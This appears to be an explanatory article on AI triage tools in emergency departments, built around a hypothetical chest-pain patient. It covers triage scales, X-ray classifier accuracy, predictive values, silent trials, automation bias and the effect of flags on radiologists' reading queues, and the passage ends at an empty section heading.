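# AI triage in emergency departments and its effect on clinicians' judgement

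## How AI triage works in an emergency department

AI triage is software that sorts patients, or their images, by urgency before a doctor has assessed them. Emergency departments use two main kinds. One uses the information a nurse records when a patient arrives to recommend a triage level, which sets the patient's place in the queue. Levels usually run from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). The other kind, the chest X-ray classifier, scores X-rays for specific findings, such as a collapsed lung, or for any abnormality, and flags those that score high.

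Staff make the final decision in both cases. The nurse can assign a different level, and a doctor still reads the X-ray. But the software's result usually reaches them before they have formed their own view, and by then it may already have changed the patient's place in the queue.

### One patient, from the door to the report

Mrs Hale, a hypothetical patient, is 58 and takes insulin for diabetes. She walks into a full emergency department at 4:10 a.m. with chest pain that began suddenly an hour earlier.

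A triage nurse sees her first. He has perhaps three to five minutes to weigh her complaint, vital signs and history, the time given in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. He enters these into the record and runs an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which shows no sign of a heart attack. Within seconds the triage software recommends level 3, with a line explaining that her age and complaint raise the risk while her normal oxygen and blood pressure lower it. The nurse had been leaning towards 2, but no bed is free and her numbers are fine, so he accepts the 3. He orders a chest X-ray, as the department's protocol allows, and she goes back to the waiting room.

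She has the X-ray at five. A minute or two later the classifier returns a score of 0.62 for pneumothorax, air around the lung that makes it collapse. The hospital has set the threshold for that finding at 0.50, so a flag appears beside her name. The flag also moves her X-ray to the top of the radiologist's list, though no radiologist will start on it before seven. The classifier also returns a score of 0.31 for a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs that holds the heart and great vessels. That score is below its threshold, so no flag appears for it.

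Because of the flag, staff move Mrs Hale to a monitored bed. The emergency doctor opens the X-ray before meeting her, with the flag in view, and makes out a fine line near the top of the left lung that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. Then he talks to her, and she mentions that the pain went straight through to her back.

The radiologist reports at twenty to eight that the line is a fold of skin and the lung is fully expanded. But the mediastinum looks wide, so the radiologist advises an urgent CT scan to check for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

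This example shows the software unfavourably. Another could just as easily show it correctly flagging a collapsed lung, so that the patient is treated two hours before any radiologist sees the image.

### From arrival data to a level

Triage scales are much older than AI triage software. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) lists the four most widely used five-level scales as the Australian, Canadian and Manchester systems and the Emergency Severity Index, which dominates in the United States. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 article on scoring systems, reports that no scale has a clear advantage over the others.

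The Emergency Severity Index assigns patients to one of five levels through a short series of questions. A patient who needs a life-saving intervention now is level 1, and a patient in a high-risk situation is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will use, such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous fluids. Several means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. The scale therefore measures danger at the top and expected workload at the bottom. For Mrs Hale, the line between levels 2 and 3 mattered most. The index's handbook, as Wandl and colleagues describe it, sets a maximum wait of ten minutes for level 2 and no maximum for levels 3 to 5.

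A triage model reaches the same five numbers by another route. Its developers take the records of past visits, for which the outcome is known, and fit a statistical model that links what staff knew on arrival to what happened later. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe the steps for one such system, TriageGO. The inputs are age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. From these the model estimates three probabilities:

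- critical care, meaning intensive care or death in hospital
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge
- admission to hospital

The system then turns the probabilities into a level using thresholds that people have chosen. A high enough risk of critical care or emergency surgery triggers a recommendation of 1 or 2. If neither risk is high enough, the probability of admission decides between 3, 4 and 5. Suppose Mrs Hale's risk of critical care is 3% and her hospital requires 5% for level 2. She gets a 3, but with a threshold of 2.5%, the same 3% risk would have given her a 2.

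The model can use only what the record holds, and none of the inputs listed above has an obvious place for pain that goes through to the back, unless the nurse writes it into the complaint. Developers also have to choose what the model learns to predict. TriageGO predicts outcomes, whereas a model trained to reproduce nurses' triage levels will reproduce their mistakes as well. Those levels are also a shaky standard for testing a model. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, an evaluation of a triage system built on a language model, used the consensus of expert nurses as its main standard and called it an imperfect proxy for how ill patients really were.

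### From an image to a flag

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. A chest X-ray classifier is normally a neural network, a model with millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on a large collection of labelled X-rays, with labels often extracted from radiologists' reports. Training gradually adjusts the numbers until X-rays with a given finding tend to score high for it and the rest tend to score low. For a new X-ray, the model produces one score per finding, typically between 0 and 1. The scores rank X-rays but are not necessarily probabilities, so a score of 0.62 for pneumothorax need not mean a 62% chance of pneumothorax. A hospital has to measure how often X-rays with that score show one.

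The threshold converts the score into a yes or a no, and most clinicians see only that result. If an X-ray scores below every threshold, the software labels it normal, either by stating that it found nothing important or by not flagging it.

In a set of 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of which show a critical finding, a classifier that flags 90% of the critical X-rays and 5% of the others would produce 45 correct flags and about 48 false ones. Slightly more than half of its flags would therefore be wrong.

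| | Critical finding | No critical finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 48 | 93 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 902 | 907 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

(The exact figure for false alarms is 47.5.)

Prevalence is the share of X-rays that show the disease, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the tool flags, 45 of 50. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged, 902 of 950, or 95%. Developers usually advertise sensitivity and specificity, but a doctor looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 45 of 93, or 48%. More than half of the flags are wrong despite the 95% specificity because healthy patients outnumber diseased ones nineteen to one, so the tool wrongly flags 48 healthy patients and correctly flags 45 diseased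 ones.

The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are free of a critical finding, is 902 of 907, or 99.4%. It is high largely because 95% of the X-rays had no critical finding to begin with.

Predictive values change with prevalence even when the tool stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 X-rays show a critical finding, the classifier flags 9 of them along with about 50 healthy ones, so a flag is right about 15% of the time. A walk-in clinic and a trauma centre could therefore use identical software and find that its flags are right at very different rates. A result's predictive value also depends on how likely the individual patient was to have the disease before the test, so doctors combine that likelihood with the result using a multiplier called the likelihood ratio.

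Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the hospital lowers it until the tool catches 48 of the 50 cases, and specificity drops to 85%, missed cases fall from 5 to 2. False alarms rise from 48 to about 143, which means three in four flags are wrong. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case causes and how staff respond to flags once they have learned to doubt them.

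### Why departments want standardised triage

The order in which patients are taken in can matter a great deal when an emergency department is full, though it hardly matters when there is a bed for everyone. Levin and colleagues put emergency visits in the United States at more than 145 million a year, with demand far beyond supply. Crowding is also dangerous in itself. Wandl and colleagues cite a cohort study in which patients admitted through a crowded emergency department had a 34% higher risk of dying within ten days than those admitted at quieter times.

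The largest measurement of the accuracy of triage by hand comes from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals between 2016 and 2020. A panel of emergency doctors and nurses defined each triage level by the treatment and resources a patient went on to need, and the researchers applied these definitions to the records. By this standard, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, giving 3.3% too low an urgency (undertriage) and 28.9% too high (overtriage). Of the patients who needed a critical intervention, 66% had received level 1 or 2, which is a sensitivity in the same sense as in the X-ray table.

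The "one in three mistriaged" figure that advocates of triage software repeat is based on definitions that use hindsight to assess nurses' decisions. A patient assigned to level 3 who turned out to need one test instead of two counts as overtriaged, although the nurse only overestimated the workload and did not endanger the patient. Sax and colleagues classed a smaller group of about 58,000 visits, roughly 1% of the total, as meaningful undertriage, including visits by people with strokes and septic shock who were sent to wait.

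Rates of undertriage differed threefold between hospitals that used the same scale. Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients after adjustment for other characteristics. Patients on insulin or a related class of diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk, so the scale worked badly for patients like Mrs Hale before any software was involved. These differences are the best argument for standardising, but a model trained on the same hospitals' records could either narrow them or preserve them.

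Later figures do not change this picture much. Wandl and colleagues pooled 27 studies covering about 511,000 patients and found that the index identified about 82% of those who soon died or went to intensive care, though individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%. The pooled figure is higher than the Californian 66% at least partly because the Californian study used a longer list of urgent treatments as its measure. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) analysed 418,025 stays at one American hospital and found that patients aged 80 and over had about twice the risk of death or early intensive care of patients aged 18 to 64 with the same triage levels. This work largely concerns the scale as nurses applied it before its fifth edition of 2023, which added guidance on bias and on recognising the sickest patients.

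*Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) reviewed eight studies in which models mostly outperformed conventional scores at identifying patients who later became critically ill. Most of those studies tested the models on old records, so no nurse had to decide how to use the model's output.

Hospitals use AI to triage X-rays because many have too few radiologists to report every chest X-ray promptly. Even fewer are available at night, when CT scans also take up their time. The emergency doctor therefore reads the X-ray first and acts on it, and the formal report follows hours later or the next day. A classifier changes which X-ray the radiologist opens first and gives the emergency doctor something like a second opinion before the report arrives.

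### What a label changes

A label, whether a triage level or a flag, has three separate effects, and much confusion about AI triage comes from running them together.

A patient's triage level can affect how long they wait for care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients with a major heart attack, an aortic dissection or bleeding around the brain, and judged that 36.7% had been undertriaged. For patients with dissection, doctors typically ordered the CT scan after 46 minutes if the patient was undertriaged and 37 minutes if not. The undertriaged group also spent about an hour longer in the department before transfer or admission. Some of that gap may reflect puzzling symptoms, which can mislead both the nurse and the doctor, though the researchers adjusted for the main complaint and vital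 signs. For heart attacks, undertriage barely changed the wait for the key test, because the protocol in those hospitals is for nurses to record an electrocardiogram straight away for any patient with a suspected heart attack, whatever their triage level.

A patient's triage level affects where they are treated, and therefore which staff and equipment are nearby if the level proves wrong. High-urgency patients go to a monitored bed. Low-urgency patients often go to a fast-track area, where they may never lie down and staff expect to discharge them quickly. Level 3 patients mostly wait, and they make up 50 to 70% of all patients, according to ACEP Now (2023), the newspaper of the American College of Emergency Physicians.

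Triage also changes what the next clinician believes about a patient. This idea owes much to Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency doctor who, according to PSNet's *In Conversation with…Pat Croskerry, MD, PhD* (2010), first trained as an experimental psychologist and was surprised by how little attention medicine paid to errors of thinking. Croskerry (2002), in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making*, listed thirty habits of thought that can lead to a wrong diagnosis. One is triage cueing, the influence of a patient's triage category or location on how later clinicians think about the case. Croskerry's example is a patient with failing sight who is sent to the eye room when the real cause is methanol poisoning. The room suggests an eye problem, so the doctor examines the eyes. Croskerry's 2003 list, reprinted as *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, includes the maxim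 "Geography is destiny". The entries are definitions with examples from practice, and the size of the effect was left for later experiments to measure. Croskerry had paramedics and nurses in mind, but the mechanism does not depend on a person choosing the room.

Anchoring is the broader habit of staying too close to the first piece of information when later information should change the judgement. Mrs Hale's doctor anchors if he hears that the pain went through to her back and still suspects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). He would be at equal risk if a colleague had suggested that diagnosis. Croskerry concedes that sticking with a first impression is often effective, which is why telling doctors to stop doing it doesn't work. To counter anchoring, emergency doctors keep a mental list of the diagnoses they must exclude before sending a patient home. Croskerry's list for chest pain includes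 aortic dissection and tension pneumothorax, the most dangerous form of collapsed lung.

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. The term comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits. The doctor shows this bias if he looks where the flag points, finds a line, and never checks the mediastinum. The bias also applies to X-rays labelled normal, where it is harder to catch because a wrong flag at least makes somebody look at the X-ray. The five missed X-rays in the table are mixed in with 902 that really are clear, and the screen shows no flag for any of them.

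## Finding out how reliable the tool is for local patients

A chest X-ray classifier comes with a sensitivity and a specificity from its developer's tests. Both figures depend on the threshold the developer used and on the patients in the test, so they may not hold at a hospital that uses a different threshold or sees different patients.

A tool's results also depend on the hospital's settings. Annalise, a commercial classifier, can detect up to 124 findings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* explains that the software's triage function prioritises an X-ray if it detects any finding on a chosen list, which each site has to write before using the tool. If one hospital includes old rib fractures on its list and another leaves them off, the same software will label different X-rays normal at the two hospitals. So a hospital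 needs to test the software with its own settings on its own patients.

### Testing before anyone sees the output

The usual way to check a tool's reliability for local patients is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live patients but clinicians don't see its output. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on developing and validating medical AI, recommends silent trials because they show how a model performs on patients unlike those in its training data, without affecting anyone's care. Tests on stored records are cheaper, but *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating clinical AI, warns that they can substantially overestimate reliability on a working ward, where information is incomplete and image quality varies.

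For X-rays, the hospital first fixes the software version, the threshold and the list of findings for the whole trial. The software scores every eligible X-ray as it arrives and stores the result where clinicians can't see it. Radiologists report as usual. Investigators then compare the stored results with the reports, or with a better test where one exists, and experts examine the disagreements. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did much the same with a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay in hospital. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the hospital ran the model on 1,052 admissions over six months without showing clinicians its predictions, and tallied the results monthly so that a decline in performance would have shown up.

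Hiding the tool's output also makes the estimate of its accuracy less biased. If emergency doctors can see the flags, they will probably order more CT scans for flagged patients than for the rest, and those scans will expose the tool's mistakes mainly among the patients it flagged. The resulting distortion in measured accuracy is called verification bias. A silent trial removes the tool's influence on who gets a scan, but most patients still don't get one. If the radiologist and the software both wrongly call an X-ray normal, that counts as a success in the trial. A hospital can partly correct for this by asking a second radiologist to reread a random sample of the X-rays on which the first radiologist and the software agreed, and by checking which of those patients came back.

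Even a well-run silent trial cannot directly show a tool's effect on workload, reporting time or decisions, because nobody acts on the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about the equivalent trials in pathology. There is also no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, and terms and reporting vary widely, according to work by Tikhomirov and colleagues cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy these tools. A buyer told that a product has passed a silent trial should ask what the investigators compared it with.

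### A year of X-rays at five NHS sites

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial of Annalise version 2.38 at five hospital sites in the United Kingdom. The trial tested whether the software could safely pick out normal X-rays, which radiologists could then leave until later. The software analysed 63,083 X-rays of adults and labelled 50,661 (80%) abnormal and 12,422 (20%) normal. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 97% and its specificity was 35%.

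Because its specificity was low, the software labelled about two thirds of the normal X-rays as abnormal. That is tolerable in a tool meant to pick out only the safest normal X-rays, but it makes the abnormal label very uninformative. The published figures imply that about 47% of all the X-rays were abnormal, and the label's positive predictive value was 57%. An abnormal label therefore raised the chance of an abnormality by only about ten percentage points.

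The negative predictive value was 94%, meaning that 6% of the normal labels, or about 750, disagreed with the reference standard, the answer that investigators treat as correct. Many of these labels were probably right. The reference standard was the radiologist's report, and because there were so many reports, Storey and colleagues used language-processing software to sort them into normal and abnormal. Such software can misread a sentence that mentions a disease only to rule it out. The expert reviewers set aside 412 cases in which the software had sorted the report incorrectly. If all 412 were among the 750 or so disagreements, as seems likely, more than half of the classifier's apparent mistakes were actually made by the sorting software.

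That leaves roughly 340 X-rays on which the classifier and the radiologist really disagreed. The experts judged 31 of these to be clinically significant misses. In most of the 31, the classifier had missed a subtle lesion or one that overlapped with something else. An X-ray flattens the chest into one picture, so a small tumour can lie behind a rib or the heart. Radiologists miss lesions like these too, and a lesion that both the radiologist and the classifier missed could not appear as a disagreement, so the true number of significant misses is probably higher than 31.

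Storey and colleagues give the rate of significant misses as 0.05%, which is 31 divided by all 63,083 X-rays. Other denominators give other rates:

| 31 misses as a share of | Number of X-rays | Rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 63,083 | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Abnormal X-rays (estimated) | 29,600 | 0.10% | 1 in 950 |
| X-rays labelled normal | 12,422 | 0.25% | 1 in 400 |

A manager can use the 0.05% to estimate how often the whole service will go wrong, but a doctor looking at a normal label needs the 0.25%, which leaves out the 50,661 X-rays labelled abnormal. Those X-rays could not have received a false normal label, so including them only lowers the rate. If another tool labelled just 1,240 of the 63,083 X-rays normal and got 31 of those seriously wrong, its miss rate would still be 0.05% of all X-rays, but one in 40 of its normal labels would be seriously wrong.

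The gap appears in older work as well. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) covers X-rays that family doctors had requested. The software labelled 20% of them normal and got 36 of those wrong, which is 0.77% of all the X-rays but about 4% of those labelled normal. The auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 errors clinically significant.

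Percentages can also mislead when they describe how well a tool identifies normal X-rays. Sridharan and colleagues tested software that sorts X-rays into normal, non-urgent and urgent, using 20,944 X-rays from the emergency department of Changi General Hospital in Singapore. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well triaging lung x-rays in real-world settings* gives the software's sensitivity for normal X-rays as 89% and its specificity as 93%. Specificity here is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software did not call normal, so it called the other 7%, about 1,000 X-rays, normal. It also labelled some 5,300 X-rays normal correctly, so about one normal label in six was wrong, although many of the mislabelled X-rays may have shown nothing urgent. For urgent X-rays the sensitivity was 82%, so the software put nearly 400 of about 2,100 into a less urgent group.

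Serious misses are rare, so a short local trial may not find any. If one in 400 normal labels is a serious miss, a hospital that stops after collecting 400 normal labels has a 37% chance of seeing none. As a rule of thumb, if a trial finds no serious misses among *n* normal labels, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 normal labels with no serious misses. If the software labelled the same share of X-rays normal as in the NHS trial, it would have to analyse about 15,000 X-rays to produce that many.

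### What an earlier version missed

Two years earlier, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, tested the same product line on stored X-rays from 1,961 patients, taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. They used version 2.2 of the software, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. Two chest radiologists, without seeing the software's output, judged 1,231 of the X-rays remarkable and 730 unremarkable, a category that included harmless abnormalities. The vendor adapted the software to give each X-ray a single score, and the researchers tried several thresholds for that score.

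| Sensitivity at the threshold | Unremarkable X-rays labelled normal | Remarkable X-rays labelled normal (approx.) | Share of normal labels that were wrong (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | 12 | 3% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | 25 | 6% |

Lowering the software's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% adds 165 correct normal labels and about 11 misses. Lowering it further to 98.0% adds only 41 more correct normal labels and about 12 more misses. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a 67-year-old woman whose X-ray the software flagged as abnormal at 99.0% but labelled normal at 98.0%. The X-ray showed a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining.

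The best threshold also depends on what the tool is used for. Maiter and colleagues, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), suggest a more specific tool for sending patients with suspected lung cancer straight to CT, and a more sensitive one for prioritising a radiologist's worklist.

Plesner and colleagues also asked whether the software's misses were worse than the radiologists'. They set its sensitivity to 87.2%, the same as that of the original radiology reports, so that each missed 158 remarkable X-rays. Another chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether the software or a radiologist had made it. This radiologist graded a miss as critical if it would have made them phone the referring doctor at once, check whether the doctor already knew, or insist on follow-up imaging. The software made 27 critical misses and the radiologists made 14, but the software made fewer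 insignificant misses, with 80 compared with the radiologists' 100.

At equal sensitivity, the software was therefore less safe than the radiologists. Plesner suggests this is because radiologists interpret an X-ray in the light of the patient's situation, which the software does not do. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. In practice, a tool that reports X-rays as normal has to be more sensitive than the radiologists it replaces. At a sensitivity of 95.4% or higher, the software's rate of critical misses was no higher than the radiologists' rate.

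The Danish and British figures are not directly comparable. The older version, at 98% sensitivity, gave a normal label to 53% of the X-rays that should have had one, and the newer version, at 97%, to only 35%. This difference doesn't show that the product got worse, because the Danish radiologists counted harmless abnormalities as unremarkable, the vendor had rebuilt the output for the study, and the British reference answers came from text-sorting software.

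### What the area under the curve measures

Studies of triage models often report the area under the curve (AUC), a single number that does not depend on a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

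Suppose a model estimates the risk of needing critical care for seven patients. The two who later need it have scores of 30% and 3%. The other five have scores of 10%, 2%, 2%, 1% and 1%. There are ten ways to pair a patient who needs critical care with one who doesn't. The patient who needs it has the higher score in nine of those pairs, so the AUC is 0.9. If the hospital requires a 5% risk for level 2, as in Mrs Hale's case, the model flags one of the two patients who need critical care, but it flags both if the hospital requires 2.5%. There is one false alarm at either threshold, and the AUC is still 0.9.

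The AUC would also stay the same if every score doubled, because the order of the patients would not change. But the patient at 3% would move to 6% and cross the 5% threshold. The AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether about 3 in 100 patients with a score of 3% go on to need critical care. A department that assigns levels by comparing risks with fixed thresholds depends on calibration.

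*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies, published from 2018 to 2021, of models that predict critical care or deterioration in adult emergency patients. The models had a pooled AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for conventional triage in the same studies, so they were clearly better at ranking patients.

It is less certain how well the models would rank patients at another hospital. The studies disagreed far more than chance would explain, and Ashour and colleagues calculate that the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. The bottom of that range is barely above the best conventional score, though conventional triage would vary between hospitals too. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage*, another review of triage models, did not pool its studies, on the grounds that the result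 would be "spuriously precise". *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* reported AUCs from 0.642 to 0.991. Its reviewers suspected that the highest might reflect overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training data, or leakage, where it has used information not available at triage.

Ashour and colleagues acknowledge that a high AUC does not establish superiority at the thresholds clinicians would use. Most of the studies did not report enough data to check this. For those that did, the reviewers projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more patients wrongly given higher priority. A department might well accept that trade-off, but the projection depends on assumptions about how common critical illness is, and no hospital has observed these results.

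### One emergency doctor and one AI, checked against CT

A hospital also needs to know whether the tool catches what its own doctors miss. If both miss the same patients, a second opinion from the software adds little. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, studied this at a teaching hospital in Mardin, Türkiye. They took 920 emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and then a CT scan within four hours. A commercial classifier, hChestXR, had scored the X-rays at its manufacturer's threshold. An emergency doctor with ten years' experience later read them without seeing its output or knowing anything about the patients. The CT report served as the reference standard for eight findings, six of which appear here:

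| Finding on CT | Total | Both found it | Only the AI | Only the doctor | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 65 | 28 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Nodule or mass | 98 | 18 | 44 | 14 | 22 |
| Rib fracture | 101 | 34 | 44 | 13 | 10 |
| Atelectasis (airless lung tissue) | 153 | 47 | 42 | 38 | 26 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 100 | 33 | 25 | 21 | 21 |
| Lung opacity (a hazy or white area) | 249 | 141 | 48 | 49 | 11 |

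The AI was far better than the doctor at finding pneumothoraces, nodules and broken ribs. It found lung opacity in 189 patients and the doctor in 190, but in 97 patients only one of them found it, so the two were not interchangeable even though their sensitivities were almost the same.

Damar and Yaman calculated what would happen if a finding counted as present whenever either the AI or the doctor reported it. Across all eight findings, sensitivity would be 90%, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 62% for the doctor alone. False alarms would rise from 181 for the AI alone to about 610. Requiring both to agree would remove nearly all the false alarms, but also more than half of the true findings. These calculations combine separate readings, and a doctor who can see the AI's answer may read the X-ray differently.

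The doctor's figures come from only one person, and they probably understate what emergency doctors can do, because in practice emergency doctors know why the patient came in. The AI's figures may be too high. Emergency doctors could see its output in routine care, and if a flag sometimes prompted the CT scan, the study would contain more of the pneumothoraces the AI had caught and fewer of those it had missed.

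The doctor and the software both missed 22 of the 98 nodules or masses, so their agreement that an X-ray is clear does not rule one out. The eight findings did not include a widened mediastinum, so a hospital could not use these figures to judge how well the software would have done with Mrs Hale's aorta.

### How patients and reference standards shift the figures

Three quarters of the patients in Mardin had at least one of the eight findings, because doctors had been worried enough to order a CT scan. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of abnormal X-rays in preventive screening between 1% and 20%. Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed at the British trial's 97% and 35%, the share of normal labels that are wrong would rise from about one in 100 where 10% of X-rays are abnormal to about one in five where 75% are.

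Sensitivity also varies, because some cases of a disease are easier to see than others. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a classifier at the University of Tokyo Hospital on X-rays of patients lying on their backs, again with CT as the reference. It found 97% of large pneumothoraces and 45% of small ones, or 61% overall. The overall figure implies that about 30% of the pneumothoraces were large and 70% were small. At a hospital with the reverse mix, the same software would find about 81%.

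The patient's position matters because air rises. The air of a pneumothorax collects at the top of the chest when a patient stands, and its edge is visible there, but when the patient lies flat it spreads across the front and down towards the base of the lung, where the edge is harder to see. In Tokyo the classifier detected 70% of the air collections in the upper part of the chest and 38% of those in the lower part. It also did worse if the patient was lying at an angle to the X-ray beam. Ten of its 19 false alarms were skin folds mistaken for a pneumothorax, as happened with both the flag and the emergency doctor's reading in Mrs Hale's case.

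Portable X-rays, which staff take at the bedside, are usually of patients too ill to stand. Damar and Yaman excluded these X-rays, so the 91% sensitivity for pneumothorax in Mardin comes from the easier images and is weak evidence of how well the tool would work in the resuscitation room.

The choice of reference standard can affect the accuracy figures as much as the choice of patients. A radiologist's report is cheap and available for every X-ray, but using it as the standard makes the radiologist right by definition. A panel of radiologists rereading the same image corrects mistakes in the report but cannot find what the image does not show. CT shows abnormalities that X-rays don't, so every reader of X-rays scores worse against it. Damar and Yaman cite a multicentre emergency study in which chest X-rays showed only 43.5% of the lung opacities visible on CT. Some of the small pneumothoraces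 that the doctor in Mardin "missed" may not have been visible on the X-ray.

CT is the better standard for testing whether the software correctly identifies disease, and an expert panel is better for testing whether it reads X-rays as well as a person could. With either standard, a hospital should measure accuracy separately for standing and portable X-rays. Otherwise, good results on the many walk-in patients with clear lungs can raise the average enough to hide poor results on the few who arrive by ambulance and cannot sit up.

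## Deciding what the AI result may change: queue position, place of care or reading

Suppose a classifier misses one collapsed lung in ten. If its output only reorders the radiologist's list, those patients wait a little longer for their reports. If the hospital has stopped reading the X-rays that the software labels normal, nobody may ever notice them. A silent trial shows how often a tool is wrong, but the harm from each error depends on what the hospital lets the result change. The main options, in rising order of consequence, are to:

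- reorder the reading list so that flagged X-rays come first
- choose where to treat the patient, for instance in a monitored bed or a fast-track area
- postpone the human reading of X-rays labelled normal
- omit that reading

Mrs Hale's hospital let a single flag do the first two.

### Moving X-rays up the reading list

In a hypothetical department, one radiologist takes an average of five minutes per X-ray, and ten X-rays arrive each hour. That is 50 minutes of work an hour, but arrivals bunch together and some X-rays take far longer than five minutes, so the average X-ray waits 25 minutes before the radiologist opens it. If the department adds a classifier that flags some X-rays, the radiologist finishes the current X-ray and then always takes flagged ones first.

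| Share of X-rays flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25 minutes |
| 10% | 4.5 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 40% | 6 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| 80% | 12.5 minutes | 75 minutes |

The average over all X-rays is 25 minutes in every row. The software doesn't reduce the reading work, so reading one patient's X-ray sooner delays others. When 10% of X-rays are flagged, this is worthwhile, because flagged X-rays are read about 20 minutes sooner and the rest about two minutes later. The trade-off gets steadily worse as the share of flagged X-rays rises. A rate near 10% is realistic for a tool that flags only urgent findings, since AuntMinnie reports that 10.2% of X-rays in the Changi General Hospital study were urgent.

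The table is calculated from three quantities. *B* is the share of time the radiologist is busy, here 50 minutes in 60, or 0.833. *F* is the share of time the radiologist spends on flagged X-rays, which is 0.083 if the classifier flags 10% of X-rays. *R* is the average time a new arrival waits for the radiologist to finish the X-ray already on the screen, here 4.17 minutes.

Wait if flagged = *R* ÷ (1 − *F*)

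Wait if not flagged = *R* ÷ [(1 − *F*) × (1 − *B*)]

With 10% flagged, the first line gives 4.17 ÷ 0.917, or 4.5 minutes, for flagged cases. Dividing that by 0.167 gives 27 minutes for the rest. The formula goes back to Cobham's 1954 work on waiting lines. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, apply a version with any number of priority levels to radiology. The FDA had cleared more than 87 triage products for medical images by then.

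The calculation assumes a single radiologist, X-rays that arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and flagged X-rays that take no longer to read than others. It also assumes that reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. In general, *R* is half the arrival rate multiplied by the average of the squared reading time, so an occasional very slow X-ray raises it substantially. If every X-ray took exactly five minutes, all the waits in the table would halve.

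The assumption of a steady rate fails at night. Mrs Hale had her X-ray at five and no radiologist started until seven, so the flag could change her X-ray's place in the queue at seven but could not shorten the two-hour wait before then.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, modelled a service with one AI tool and found that it saved the most time in busy, short-staffed settings. In the example above, if six X-rays arrive each hour instead of ten, the average wait without AI is five minutes, and a flag saves just over two. If eleven arrive, the average wait is 55 minutes and a flag saves 50. Thompson and colleagues also assumed that the radiologist drops the current X-ray as soon as a flagged one appears, because many products are designed with that in mind. This would cut the flagged wait in the example from 4.5 minutes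 to about half a minute, but the radiologist would be constantly interrupted.

### Who pays for the time saved

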